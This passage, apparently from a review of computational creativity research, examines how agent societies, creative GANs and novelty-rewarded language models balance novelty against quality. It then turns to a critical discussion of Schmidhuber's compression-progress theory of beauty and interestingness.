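These agents never needed protection from excessive novelty, probably because spirographs have a limited range of patterns. Any two numbers an agent chooses produce either loops or, when the pattern falls outside the image, a blank page. Formulas like those that Saunders and Gero's agents evolve can produce a much wider range of images, so removing the upper limit on novelty would be riskier for those agents.

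The two societies also give individual agents different powers. In the rules that Motz reproduces, one interested receiver can get an image into the archive, whereas in the spirograph society one unimpressed agent can keep a pattern out. A veto works well when all the agents want the same thing, as they do in the spirograph society. If the two cliques in *The Digital Clockwork Muse* had had a veto, each could have blocked the other's work, and the archive might have stayed nearly empty. Linkola and colleagues think agents should be less ready to veto work for lacking beauty than for lacking novelty, because beauty is more subjective.

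Another possible explanation for the inverted U is that it combines novelty with usefulness. Familiar artefacts add nothing new, and very strange ones may be impossible to use, so the combined score could peak at intermediate novelty. If this is right, a designer could score novelty and usefulness separately without assuming an inverted U.

### Scaling the model to 500 agents

Saunders and Gero produced cliques by choosing two preferred novelties. Motz, in a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, asked whether cliques would form in a large enough population without choosing the preferences in advance. The simulations had between 20 and 500 agents. Each agent drew its preferred novelty at random from a bell curve centred on 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and sent its better images to randomly chosen agents. The number of recipients was fixed for each simulation, from one to the whole population.

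Motz passed each image through part of ResNet-18, a neural network trained to recognise objects in photographs, because training a self-organising map for every agent would have taken too long. The program compared the resulting features with the most similar ones in the agent's memory, then rescaled each novelty score against the last 10,000 so that nearly all fell between 0 and 1.

Because of this rescaling, a preferred novelty of 0.5 in Motz's agents is the middle of whatever range the recent images cover, whereas a novelty of 11 in Saunders and Gero's agents always stands for the same distance. If all the images became more alike, a smaller difference would count as moderately novel to Motz's agents, and they might remain interested even as the variety of their work declined.

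Motz tested whether cliques had formed using modularity, which measures how much more often links fall inside groups than they would by chance. The criterion was a modularity above 0.3 for at least 1,000 steps, and no population met it. Modularity peaked at 0.35 to 0.37 within the first 100 steps and was below 0.1 after about 2,000. A diagram of one 100-agent network appeared to show four distinct clusters, but the network's modularity was also below 0.1 by then.

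The result is weaker evidence against cliques than it seems. Saunders and Gero looked for cliques in the credit that agents gave one another. Motz recorded every attempt to communicate, including failed ones, and the agents chose their recipients at random. If the modularity scores come from this full record, they had to fall as random messages gradually connected every agent to every other. The path lengths fit this explanation, since agents in most simulations ended up an average of only 1.2 to 1.6 links apart. A network containing only the images that receivers liked would have been a better test for cliques.

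The spread of preferences would also make sharp divisions unlikely. With the curve that Motz used, an agent with a preferred novelty of 0.4 gives an image at 0.6 a score of about 0.4, half the agent's maximum. Most agents therefore have some interest in what their neighbours on the scale like, and the population has no gap at which it could split. This supports the idea that the cliques of 2001 came from the distance between the two chosen preferences, though confirming it would require a run with two separated groups of several hundred agents.

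In a control simulation, Motz gave 20 agents identical preferences. Their average interest in the images they received settled at about 0.12, the lowest of any population, while the others settled at up to 0.17. This is puzzling because in *The Digital Clockwork Muse*, agents with the same preference were the most interested in each other's work. The difference is small and the rescaling might explain it, but it suggests that shared preferences don't guarantee mutual interest once the novelty measure changes.

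Motz tested the largest population least thoroughly. With 500 agents, each step took 15 to 30 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, so Motz could only try one or two recipients per image. According to the thesis's results section, modularity peaked above 0.35 in every population, but according to its discussion, it stayed below 0.25 with 500 agents. Cliques fail the criterion either way, but the figures are too inconsistent for a detailed comparison between populations.

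Agents that choose whom to deal with might form more lasting groups. Linkola describes experiments, run with Otto Hantula, in which agents made abstract images alone and in pairs. They judged images by various aesthetic measures and learned from one another's work who would make a good partner. It worked better for an agent to choose a partner whose images it liked than one who liked its images, although the way the pairs worked together may have favoured the first method.

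When the agents could also change their aesthetic goals freely, they produced more novel and valuable images, but the society became erratic. Agents would all move towards the same promising goal at once, so it was crowded by the time they arrived. Linkola suggests that letting them move one at a time might solve this, but someone would have to decide the order.

### Language games and singing robots

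Agents in a society can apply a hedonic function to their requests as well as to their products. Zhang and Saunders, in *Exploring Conceptual Space in Language Games Using Hedonic Functions*, simulated six agents that invent words for coloured shapes. The agents first played a guessing game until they succeeded 60% of the time. In this game, one agent names an object and another tries to identify it. One agent then became a client and the other five became designers. In each round, the client requested an object by combining a word for a colour with a word for a shape, the designers offered objects they associated with those words, and the client picked one.

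Zhang and Saunders copied the trained agents into four groups, so that all four started with the same vocabulary, and ran each group for 1,000 rounds. One group didn't use a hedonic function. In the other three, the client used a hedonic function to choose among the designers' objects, among its own possible requests, or both.

When the client applied the hedonic function only to objects, the agents explored more new objects and formed many more associations between words and objects. When it applied the function to both objects and words, the number of associations fell sharply, and the client's total was lower than with no hedonic function. The agents reused a small set of words and attached many meanings to each.

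The opposite effects make sense because the client measured novelty differently for objects and requests. For objects, it measured how far an offer was from what it had in mind, so it rewarded designers for slightly misunderstanding the request. For requests, it measured how often the agents had used a word, so it favoured words already in moderate use. A preference for intermediate novelty can therefore widen or narrow a search, depending on how the agent measures novelty.

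The experiment can't show whether the inverted-U shape of the hedonic function mattered. In the group without a hedonic function, the client took the object closest to its request, and the round failed if that object belonged to the wrong category. A client that picked objects at random, or always took the most distant one, might also have discovered more than this one did. Zhang and Saunders conclude that interesting requests may matter more than interesting products, but the experiment used only one small population and one client, so this is better treated as a hypothesis.

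In *Accomplice*, Saunders and Gemeinboeck describe a society of this kind that exists outside a simulation. Curious Whispers 2.0 is a small group of mobile robots that make up simple songs and play them to one another. Each robot has a speaker, a microphone and a plastic hood. It can close the hood to rehearse a new song, hearing and judging it with the same equipment it uses to listen to the others. If it values a song by another robot, it tries to compose a variation.

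People can join in with a three-button synthesiser. If a robot finds a visitor's tune interesting, it adopts the tune, so a fragment of a well-known song can spread through the group. The robots keep exchanging songs when nobody is there, and a visitor takes part as an ordinary member of the society.

Saunders and Gemeinboeck say that the robots judge both novelty and value, but they don't give a formula for either or report how the songs changed. Their account therefore doesn't show whether the robots prefer intermediate novelty, or whether a visitor's tune lasts longer than one made up by a robot. A researcher could answer the second question by recording the robots in a gallery for a few days and following each visitor's tune from robot to robot, since those tunes would come from outside the system.

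## Limiting novelty by a second criterion in generative networks and language models

The falling half of a hedonic function lowers the score of every very novel artefact, good or bad. To keep the good ones, a designer can leave out the falling half and add a separate test, such as whether a picture still looks like a painting or whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. The reward can then keep rising with novelty, because the test is meant to reject the bad artefacts.

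### Paintings that fit no style

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. Training rewards the generator when the discriminator classifies its images as real. If the real images are paintings, the generator learns to make pictures that resemble existing paintings, and nothing in its training rewards a new kind of picture.

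In *CAN* (2017), Elgammal, Liu and colleagues added such a reward. They trained a "creative adversarial network" on 75,753 paintings in 25 styles, from Early Renaissance to Pop Art. Its discriminator learns to recognise a painting's style as well as whether it is real. The generator tries to minimise

log(1 − a) − Σₖ [(1/K) log sₖ + (1 − 1/K) log(1 − sₖ)]

Here a is the discriminator's probability that the generated image is real art, sₖ is its probability that the image belongs to style k, and K is the number of styles. The first term falls as the image looks more like art. The rest of the formula, the style-ambiguity term, is smallest when every style is equally probable. With 25 styles and natural logarithms, it equals about 4.2 if the discriminator gives each style 4%. If the discriminator gives one style 99% and divides the remainder equally among the others, the term rises to about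 11.9.

Elgammal and colleagues based this design on Berlyne and Martindale. Martindale thought that artists under his Law of Novelty raise the arousal potential of their work as little as they can, because a large increase would activate Berlyne's aversion system. He thought they sometimes achieve this small increase by breaking with an established style. In the network, the style term encourages such a break and the art term keeps it small.

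Neither term is an inverted U, because the style term never penalises an image for being too ambiguous and the art term never penalises one for being too familiar. Their sum could favour moderate novelty only if images that fit no style also tend to look less like art. Style ambiguity also isn't quite the same as novelty, since an old painting that fits none of the 25 styles would score well on the style term.

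### What the ratings of the paintings measured

Elgammal and colleagues showed online workers images from their network and from a plain GAN, along with paintings by Abstract Expressionists and paintings shown at Art Basel in 2016. Each image received ten responses per survey. The first survey asked whether an artist or a computer had made the image and how much the viewer liked it. The second asked about liking, novelty and similar qualities before asking who had made the image, and it also used a higher-resolution plain GAN.

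| Images | "By an artist", first survey | "By an artist", second survey | Novelty (1–5), second survey | Liking (1–5), second survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative adversarial network | 53% | 75% | 3.27 | 3.30 |
| Plain GAN | 35% | 65% | 3.08 | 3.23 |
| Abstract Expressionists | 85% | 85% | 3.03 | 3.38 |
| Art Basel 2016 | 41% | 48% | 2.69 | 2.95 |

In a third survey, 21 people rated the network's images as more intentional, structured, communicative and inspiring than either set of human paintings. Elgammal and colleagues had predicted the opposite.

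These results are weak evidence of creativity. Elgammal and colleagues point out that a program that copied human paintings perfectly would pass for an artist even more often. The percentages also depend heavily on the survey, since the same images from the network scored 53% in one and 75% in another. The Art Basel comparison is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers excluded paintings with clear figures or obvious brush strokes, which are the best clues that a person made them.

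Another experiment isolated the effect of the style-ambiguity term by having art history students compare the network's images with those of a version that learned about styles but had no reward for ambiguity. The students chose the full network's images as more novel 59% of the time and as more appealing 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The term therefore seems to help somewhat. But the experiment only compared networks with and without the term, so it can't show whether people prefer a moderate amount of ambiguity to a large one.

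### A Wundt curve for clothes

Sbai, Elhoseiny and colleagues (2018), in *Design Inspiration from Generative Networks*, trained GANs on 4,157 pictures of clothes, using several network designs and several rewards for departing from known shapes and textures. Their most successful reward was a variant of the style-ambiguity term that treats the categories as alternatives whose probabilities add up to one, instead of using a separate yes-or-no classification for each category as the original does.

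For each model, about 90 people rated 800 images, and each image received five ratings. Raters found novelty hard to judge, so Sbai and colleagues measured it as an image's average distance from its ten nearest training images, using 512 features from a network trained to recognise objects. When they plotted each model's average liking against its average distance, they saw a Wundt curve. The plain GAN's images were farthest from the training images, at 14.2, and scored 3.22 out of 5 for liking. The two best-liked models, both with the new reward, scored 3.78 and 3.72 at distances of 13.1 and 13.8. The model whose images were closest to the training images, at 12.3, scored 3.39.

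The evidence for the curve is weaker than this suggests. Of the 21 models in the study's tables, 18 had distances between 12.7 and 13.9, and within that range people liked the models in the middle no better than those at either end. The rise therefore depends on one model and the fall on two. The results for individual images also conflict. In a random sample, liking increased with distance (a correlation of 0.46), but among the sets selected by various measures, the most popular was the one closest to the training images.

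Distance is also an imperfect measure of novelty because, as Sbai and colleagues acknowledge, a large distance can mean a badly drawn image as well as an original one. The falling half of their curve may therefore show only that people dislike badly drawn coats.

*Creative Image Generation with Diffusion Models* (2026) shows what can happen without a second criterion. The method gradually pushes an image generator towards less probable images, while "pullback" mechanisms stop it from going too far. In one experiment, the researchers switched off the pullback and asked people to rate pictures of an alien for creativity. As training went on, the ratings rose to about 4 out of 5, then fell to 0. The experiment covered one subject and five training runs, so it illustrates the effect more than it tests it, but the ratings clearly formed an inverted U even though none was built into the program.

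### Adding, multiplying and gating

When a system rewards both novelty and quality, the way it combines them determines whether high novelty can make up for poor quality. Suppose one text has a novelty of 1.0 and a quality of 0.1, while another has a novelty of 0.4 and a quality of 0.6. Adding the two values ranks the first text higher, at 1.1 to 1.0, but multiplying them ranks the second higher, at 0.24 to 0.10. A gate rewards novelty only if quality reaches a set minimum. With a minimum of 0.5, the first text scores 0.1 for its quality alone, while the second still scores 1.0.

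Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, add. They start from direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the response that people preferred more likely relative to the other. They then multiply the training loss for each pair by

λ_d · diversity + λ_n · novelty + λ_s · surprise + λ_q · quality

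where each λ is a weight that the designer chooses, and all four scores describe the preferred response. Pairs with an unusual preferred response therefore influence the model more. The sum has no upper limit on novelty short of the top of its scale. But a strange response counts as preferred only if human raters gave it a higher creativity score than its rival, so their judgments act as a second criterion even when the weight on quality is zero.

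The novelty measure in this sum takes the average distance in meaning between the words of a response and compares it with the same average for other responses to the prompt. Only the size of the difference matters, so a response whose words are unusually closely related also counts as novel.

Models rewarded for one trait, such as novelty, scored highest on that trait. Adding a quality score from a separate model trained on human preferences lowered the result. Human judgments showed a similar effect. In 320 comparisons of sentence completions, the version rewarded for diversity, novelty and surprise beat all the models it was compared with, including GPT-4o, while the version also rewarded for quality did slightly less well. The comparisons used only four prompts, so they are weak evidence that a quality score makes writing less creative. Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed more unsafe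 or toxic responses from their models, even to harmless prompts, so the quality score evidently doesn't test for safety.

*Creative Preference Optimization* rewards novelty in texts that people have already judged, whereas the newer systems mostly score a model's own answers during training. Many of them reward diversity, the distance between an answer and the model's other answers to the same prompt, which is novelty relative to a single batch. *Creative Priming* (2026) multiplies quality by diversity. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) and *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) use gates, because a model can otherwise raise its diversity score with malformed or irrelevant text. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) uses a gate in testing, comparing models on novelty only if their words fit the prompt significantly better than random words do.

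### Paying for novelty only in correct answers

A gate is most reliable when a program can check the answer. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, used one to train small language models on maths problems. The model writes six answers to each problem, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. If all six are correct, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the problem. *ExTra* therefore adds a bonus:

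bonus = 1 − similarity to the closest stored answer, if the answer is correct; otherwise 0

The program compares answers by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It uses the same nearest-item rule that Macedo and Cardoso's exploring agents apply to objects. The bonus keeps rising with novelty, so it is largest for a correct solution unlike any in memory.

For the language model Qwen3-1.7B, the full method raised the average accuracy of single answers on six sets of maths problems from 47.1% to 52.0%. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 66.4% to 73.2%. Part of this gain comes from another technique, which restarts hard problems from promising partial solutions. With the novelty bonus alone, the model reached 51.1% and 70.6%.

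Even with this gate, a large bonus can reduce accuracy. When Hu and colleagues multiplied the bonus by five, single-answer accuracy fell to 41.6%, below the 48.0% they got with no bonus. They concluded that novelty should complement correctness and not dominate it.

The effect may come from rewarding unreliable methods. Suppose half the answers in a group are correct, so that a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1 before any bonus. A familiar method that works nine times out of ten and has no novelty earns 0.8 on average. An unusual method that works four times out of ten and has a novelty of 0.7 earns 0.08 with the normal bonus but 1.2 with the larger one. With the larger bonus, training would therefore favour the less reliable method, even though wrong answers never receive a bonus.

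*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also describes a bonus for unusual correct answers, but measures how surprising they are to a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The frozen copy prevents habituation, so a kind of answer that was surprising at the start still earns the bonus after thousands of repetitions. In *ExTra*, the same answer loses its bonus while a copy of that answer remains in memory. The frozen copy has the advantage that the target doesn't drift towards what the model already does well.

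### Originality against usefulness

Outside mathematics, originality and usefulness often conflict, and *CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly. Its method finds and strengthens the connections in a language model that matter for prompts such as "Surprise me" but not for prompts such as "Be precise". It doesn't use a novelty score.

People rated the models' ideas for new uses of everyday objects. Strengthening the connections made the ideas more original and surprising, but less useful. One of the top-rated ideas was to turn a book into a giant marimba, which raters found very original but less useful than average. Utility was already negatively correlated with originality (−0.49) and surprise (−0.64) among ideas from the unmodified models.

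A correlation of −0.49 means that originality accounts for about a quarter of the variation in utility. Many ideas can therefore be both original and useful, and an upper limit on novelty would exclude some of them. Schapiro and colleagues also tested whether their method improved the trade-off or only increased originality at the expense of usefulness. A combined measure of originality, surprise and utility rose by 15%, but the change wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.18).

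How the designer combines the two scores determines whether such a trade-off produces an inverted U. Suppose novelty n runs from 0 to 1 and usefulness is 1 − n. The product n(1 − n) peaks at a novelty of 0.5. If the designer instead rewards novelty only when usefulness is at least 0.4, the bonus rises with novelty up to 0.6 and is zero above that. Adding the two scores with equal weights gives every artefact a score of 1, while unequal weights give the highest score to an artefact at one extreme of novelty.

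None of the systems in the table uses an inverted-U hedonic function.

| System | What it encourages | What limits novelty | Resemblance to an inverted U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative adversarial network (Elgammal and colleagues) | Images that fit no known style | The image must look like art | Possible, from the sum of the two terms |
| Fashion networks (Sbai and colleagues) | Clothes that fit no known shape or texture | The image must look like real clothes | A weak hump in people's ratings |
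| *Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada and colleagues) | Diversity, novelty and surprise | Human preferences and an optional quality score | None in the formula |
| *ExTra* (Hu and colleagues) | Distance from stored answers | The answer must be correct | None, since the bonus keeps rising |
| *CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro and colleagues) | Original ideas, with no score | No separate test | None |

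### Judging value or capping novelty

A second criterion is clearly better than a hedonic function when a program can check value independently of novelty. An agent with a hedonic function might score a correct proof lower if its method is completely new than if it is slightly unusual. *ExTra* rewards the completely new method more and gives no bonus to a wrong proof that is equally novel.

In art, the second criterion may in effect be an upper limit on novelty. The discriminator in Elgammal and colleagues' creative adversarial network learns what art is from existing paintings, so it is likely to reject a picture that is unlike all of them. A discriminator trained only on paintings made before 1850 would probably reject Abstract Expressionist paintings.

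Judges of writing have similar limits. *RLMR* (2025) combines a score for literary quality with checks on requirements such as length and format. These requirements are easy to check, but literary quality is hard to score. The judge of stories in *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) reached only 68% alignment with human judgments of creativity. Even a judge that agrees with most readers could reject what a writer needs. *Between Predictability and Randomness* (Vechtomova, 2025) suggests that lines midway between random and predictable are the most useful for starting a poem. Vechtomova's evidence is a poem she composed from lines by an older type of text generator, whose incomplete and oddly constructed sentences she found more inspiring than a large language model's polished verse. A quality gate that enforced correct grammar would have removed some of those sentences.

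A hedonic function avoids this problem because it needs only a memory and a measure of distance. It suits an agent that explores an unfamiliar environment, where nobody has defined what a good discovery is.

An upper limit on novelty may be worth keeping even when a judge is available. A judge trained on examples is usually least reliable on artefacts unlike those examples, and a reward for novelty pushes an agent towards such artefacts. A designer could therefore use the judge to choose among moderately novel artefacts and the limit to exclude those too strange for it to assess. The limit would depend on the judge's training examples, and it could rise as people rated stranger artefacts and added them to the training set.

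## Compression progress as a theory of beauty and interestingness

A hedonic function gives the same score to two artefacts that lie equally far from an agent's memory, even if one is noise and the other follows a rule that the agent could learn. Schmidhuber's theory scores them differently because it rewards the agent for what it learns. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) also offers it as a theory of human taste. He argues that people enjoy paintings, songs, jokes and scientific discoveries because each one helps them find a shorter description of what they have experienced.

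### An observer that compresses its history

The theory starts with an observer, either a person or a program, that stores its whole history of actions, observations and rewards. Schmidhuber thinks people might have room for this. He estimates that half of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, at 6 bits each, could record a lifetime of three billion seconds at about 100,000 bits per second, roughly what a film of reasonable resolution needs. The estimate doesn't show that brains use the space this way, and people forget a great deal. But the theory may not need perfect storage, since early programs based on it used only parts of their history.

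The observer also tries to compress its history, which means finding a shorter description from which it can reconstruct the original exactly. Good predictions make this possible, because an observer that predicts most of its observations correctly only has to store the predictor, the observations it got wrong and when they occurred. If it predicts probabilities, an event that it expected with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode. An event with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10.

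The compressor is limited, but it can learn. When it finds a way to describe the history in fewer bits, the observer receives an intrinsic reward proportional to the number of bits saved. This saving is called compression progress. A separate controller uses reinforcement learning to choose actions that should lead to more compression progress.

Schmidhuber would build in a reward for compression progress because a short explanation of the past usually helps to predict the future, and because outside rewards such as food or points may be too rare for an agent to learn from alone. He sets aside the possibility that curiosity could harm the observer.

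### The formulas for beauty, interestingness and reward

The overview page by Schmidhuber, *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, gives two definitions. For data D and an observer whose state at time t is O(t),

B(D, O(t)) = −(number of bits the observer needs to encode D)

I(D, O(t)) = B(D, O(t)) − B(D, O(t−1))

B is the subjective beauty of the data, so data with a shorter description are more beautiful. The 2008 paper leaves out the minus sign, which makes beauty proportional to the number of bits. This must be a slip, because the simplest pattern is the most beautiful in all its examples. In one example, an observer stores an average face and encodes each new face by how it differs from the average, so a face close to the average needs few bits and counts as beautiful.

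Interestingness, I, is the rate at which data become more compressible to the observer. A familiar face can be beautiful without being interesting, because the observer has nothing more to learn about how to encode it.

The intrinsic reward applies the same idea to the observer's whole history. In its simplest form, it is

r(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1))

Here h(≤t+1) is the history up to and including the latest observation, p(t) and p(t+1) are the compressors before and after learning, and C is the number of bits each compressor needs to encode that history.

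The old and new compressors have to encode the same data. Suppose the old compressor needed 1,000 bits for yesterday's history and needs 1,200 with today's observations added. After learning, the new compressor encodes all of it in 1,100 bits, so the reward is 100. Comparing 1,100 with yesterday's 1,000 would show a loss of 100 bits only because there is now more data to encode.

Schmidhuber (2010) explains in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* that C must also include the length of the predictor. Otherwise, a predictor could memorise the entire history and make no errors without finding any regularity. Schmidhuber also describes a version of C that adds the logarithm of the computing time, so that halving the time is worth as much as saving one bit.

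### What a thousand digits pay

A sequence of 1,000 decimal digits shows how the reward works. An observer that sees no pattern in it needs log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits to encode each digit and about 3,322 bits for the whole sequence.

If the digits are random, studying them doesn't help. They still take about 3,322 bits to encode, so the reward is zero. A random sequence can contain accidental patterns, but any given compressor can shorten fewer than one sequence in 100,000 by even 20 bits.

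Now suppose the sequence consists of one ten-digit block repeated 100 times. Storing it takes the same 3,322 bits until the observer notices the repetition. The observer can then store the block in about 33 bits and use perhaps 70 more for an instruction to repeat it 100 times. The total falls to about 100 bits, so the observer receives a reward of about 3,200, but it receives no further reward for reading the sequence again.

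| Sequence | Bits before study | Bits after study | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random digits | 3,322 | 3,322 | 0 |
| Repeated block, not noticed at first | 3,322 | 100 | 3,222 |
| Repeated block, already known | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Digits of π, later produced by a 1,000-bit program | 3,322 | 1,000 | 2,322 |
| A thousand zeros, recognised at once | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The bit counts for the compressed sequences are rough or assumed, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. A sequence is interesting only if it has a regularity that the observer doesn't know yet and can learn. Once the observer has learned the regularity in the repeated block, the block keeps its high beauty of −100 but is no longer interesting.

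Learning in stages doesn't change the total reward. If the block contains only five different digits, an observer might notice this first and shorten the encoding to about 2,330 bits, for a reward of 992. Noticing the repetition later would earn the remaining 2,230. The rewards from a fixed set of data can therefore never add up to more than the length of its original encoding.

The reward an agent can earn from a sequence depends on the kind of compressor it uses. In the digits of π, any short run appears about as often as it would in a random sequence, so a program that only counts such runs will never predict the digits better than chance. A program that searches for algorithms could find the rule that generates the digits and earn a large reward.

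### From prediction error to compression

Schmidhuber's first curious agents, described in 1990 and 1991, used prediction error rather than a measure of compression. One neural network predicted what the agent would observe, and a controller received a reward in proportion to the gap between the prediction and the observation. The idea was that a large error shows where the network still has something to learn. As its predictions improve, the error and the reward both fall, and the controller moves on.

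Rewarding an agent for prediction error assumes that its network will improve wherever the error is high. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), Schmidhuber points out that an agent in a partly random environment would keep earning rewards from events that nobody can predict. He also wanted the agent to learn easy things before hard ones, but it can't tell which are easy from the size of its errors.

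The new agent received a reward for expected improvement in its predictions. A second network, the confidence network, learned to estimate the size of the first network's error in each situation. Both networks learned from each observation, and the agent's reward was the resulting decrease in the estimate. For example, if the estimated error fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the reward would be 0.1.

Schmidhuber also described a version in which the second network learned to predict how each learning step would change the first network's output. A learnable event pushes the output repeatedly in the same direction, while random events push it up one moment and down the next, so the expected change from them is close to zero.

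He tested the confidence version in a simulated world with 100 states, where some reactions to the agent's actions were fixed and others were random. The error in predicting the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. The experiment didn't include an agent rewarded for prediction error, so it doesn't show that rewarding improvement works better than rewarding error.

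In 1995, Schmidhuber and his colleagues began to measure learning by how much an observation changed the agent's probabilities for what would happen next. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Yanagisawa later used to define perceived novelty. This brought the reward closer to compression, because better probabilities allow shorter codes. However, such an agent could find only statistical regularities, so it would have missed the rule that generates the digits of π.

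The next system, developed from 1997, could in principle discover any rule that a computer can follow. Its two opposing modules proposed small programs as experiments and bet on the results. When they disagreed, the system ran the program, and the module that predicted wrongly lost its bet to the other.

Schmidhuber (2006), in *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, combined these ideas in a general framework in which a compressor works on the agent's entire history. He said he knew of no experiment that had used a performance measure covering the whole history. In 2010, practical systems still used only parts of the history, because checking all of it takes longer as it grows. The early experiments therefore tested approximations of the theory, mostly to see whether curiosity helps an agent learn. They didn't test whether compression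 progress produces anything like an experience of beauty.

### Art, music, jokes and science

Schmidhuber's example from the visual arts is his own drawing of a butterfly approaching a vase with a flower. He calls such work low-complexity art, because a very short program can produce it. The construction starts with a circular frame. The leftmost point of the frame is the centre of another circle of the same size. Each point where two circles of equal size touch or cross becomes the centre of two more circles, one of the same size and one half as large. Every line in the drawing is an arc of one of these circles, beginning and ending where circles meet.

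An observer who knows the rule can store a line by recording only which circle it belongs to and where it starts and stops. Large circles are rare, so identifying one takes few bits. If the number of circles quadruples each time the radius halves, each halving adds 2 bits to the number needed to identify a circle. An observer who doesn't know the rule has to store the shape of every curve separately.

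According to Schmidhuber, people who understand the construction tend to appreciate the drawing more, and most others at least notice that the curves fit together. His explanation is that they enjoy finding the shorter description. But they may also admire the skill. Schmidhuber needed thousands of attempts to make another drawing by this method, and a viewer who learns the rule will realise how hard it is to draw anything recognisable while following it.

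Schmidhuber's musical example is Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone technique. He suggests that this music is less popular than Bach or pop because its structure is less obvious, and that people who have studied the technique tend to like it more. Knowing the structure can save many bits. The composer puts the twelve notes of the octave in a fixed order, called a row, and builds the piece from up to 48 versions of it, made for example by playing it backwards or starting on another note. A listener who hears the twelve notes as unrelated needs 12 × log₂ 12, or about 43 bits, to store their pitches. A listener who knows the row needs fewer than 6 bits to identify which of the 48 versions is playing.

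However, this saving requires the listener to recognise the row by ear. Someone who has read about the technique but can't hear the row still needs about 43 bits. Also, people who already like Schönberg are more likely to study his methods, so their greater appreciation may not come from compression.

In Schmidhuber's joke, the "Four Big F's" that drive living things are feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. A reader expects the last word to begin with F, so "mating" is surprising and takes extra bits to store. The reader then realises that it replaces a rude word that does begin with F, so the punch line fits the pattern and takes fewer bits. If the number of bits falls from 15 to 5, the reward is 10. A random word in the same place would have been just as surprising, but it wouldn't have been funny because no later discovery would have reduced the bits needed to store it.

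This explains why a joke needs more than surprise, but not why it makes people laugh. Learning a spelling rule probably saves more bits than getting a pun, but it rarely makes people laugh. Schmidhuber might answer that the speed of the saving matters, since a joke delivers its saving in about a second. This would also explain why a joke is less funny when someone has to explain it slowly. But many quick insights, such as recognising a face in a crowd, don't make people laugh either.

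Newton's law of gravity is the scientific example. Suppose a physicist records 1,000 distances that objects have fallen, each between 0 and 10 metres and measured to the nearest millimetre. With 10,000 possible values, each distance takes about 13.3 bits. If the law predicts each distance to within about ten possible values, the physicist needs only 3.3 bits to record the error for each distance. Even though its predictions are imperfect, the law saves about 10,000 bits in total, minus the bits needed to state it.

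Schmidhuber calls an unusually large saving of this kind a discovery. Einstein's general relativity brought further progress by explaining observations that deviate from Newton's predictions. Hudson (2011) uses the same example to explore Schmidhuber's idea that artistic beauty and scientific insight share a mental process, but presents the idea as a hypothesis.

Einstein's theory also shows a problem with measuring beauty by bits saved. Its predictions for everyday measurements are almost identical to Newton's, so it saves very few additional bits, and its equations take longer to state. Physicists who find it more beautiful must be responding to something besides the bits saved on ordinary data, perhaps the way a single principle explains several puzzling deviations at once.

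For Schmidhuber, the main difference between art and science is that a scientist writes down the new regularity. Someone looking at a painting may feel the progress without being able to say which of their memories have become easier to compress.

### Is a blank canvas the most beautiful painting?

Schmidhuber has two replies to the objection that his theory should rank a blank canvas above every painting in a museum because it takes hardly any bits to encode. He compares beauty only among patterns that an observer regards as comparable, so a simple portrait is ranked against other portraits, not against a blank canvas. He also says that a blank canvas is boring, because the observer has nothing to learn from it.

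Karl Friston and colleagues proposed that agents act to make their observations match their predictions, which raises the question of why such an agent wouldn't just sit in a dark room. Schmidhuber argues that under his theory, the room stops being rewarding as soon as the agent can predict it, so the agent leaves to find something new.

The reply about boredom is the better one. The restriction to comparable patterns depends on what observers consider comparable, which the theory doesn't explain. Some painters have exhibited white canvases, and visitors compare them with the other paintings in the room. Boredom follows directly from the formula for interestingness. Schmidhuber also relies on this reply on his overview page, where he uses "aesthetic value" to mean interestingness and says that compressibility alone isn't artistic value. When many people call a painting beautiful, they may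 therefore mean something closer to I than to B.

But interestingness has the opposite problem. It rewards each discovery only once, while people return to favourite songs for decades. Schmidhuber could say that a rich piece still has regularities to discover on the fiftieth hearing, but this is less plausible for a nursery rhyme. B fits better here, because a repeated song takes fewer bits to encode, so its beauty should rise and then level off. This agrees with Madison and Schiölde's finding that people liked music more after repeated listening, even when it was simple. But if liking sometimes follows B and sometimes I, the theory can explain both a rise and a fall in liking. To make a prediction, a researcher has to say in advance whether a rating measures B or I.

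### Dependence on the observer

One observer can make 3,222 bits of compression progress on a repeated block of digits while another makes none. Schmidhuber regards this difference between observers as a strength of the theory. Earlier writers who applied information theory to art, such as Max Bense, looked for an ideal ratio between the expected and the unexpected in the work itself. Schmidhuber doesn't need such a ratio, because the value of a work depends on what a particular observer knows and can learn. He uses this to explain why two people can disagree about the same piece by Schönberg.

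The theory's dependence on the observer's compressor also makes it hard to refute. A defender can say that anyone who loves a piece of music discovered a regularity in it, and that anyone who hates it didn't. These explanations are empty unless a researcher can measure the person's compressor independently.

A standard computer program is a poor substitute because its measure of complexity can differ from what a person hears, as it did in Bellmann and colleagues' experiment with tones. Schmidhuber recognised this difficulty in 2006, writing that automating the production of art that most people like would require a better understanding of how people make predictions. He suggested that popular artists may have acquired this understanding intuitively.

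### Emotion, meaning and social value

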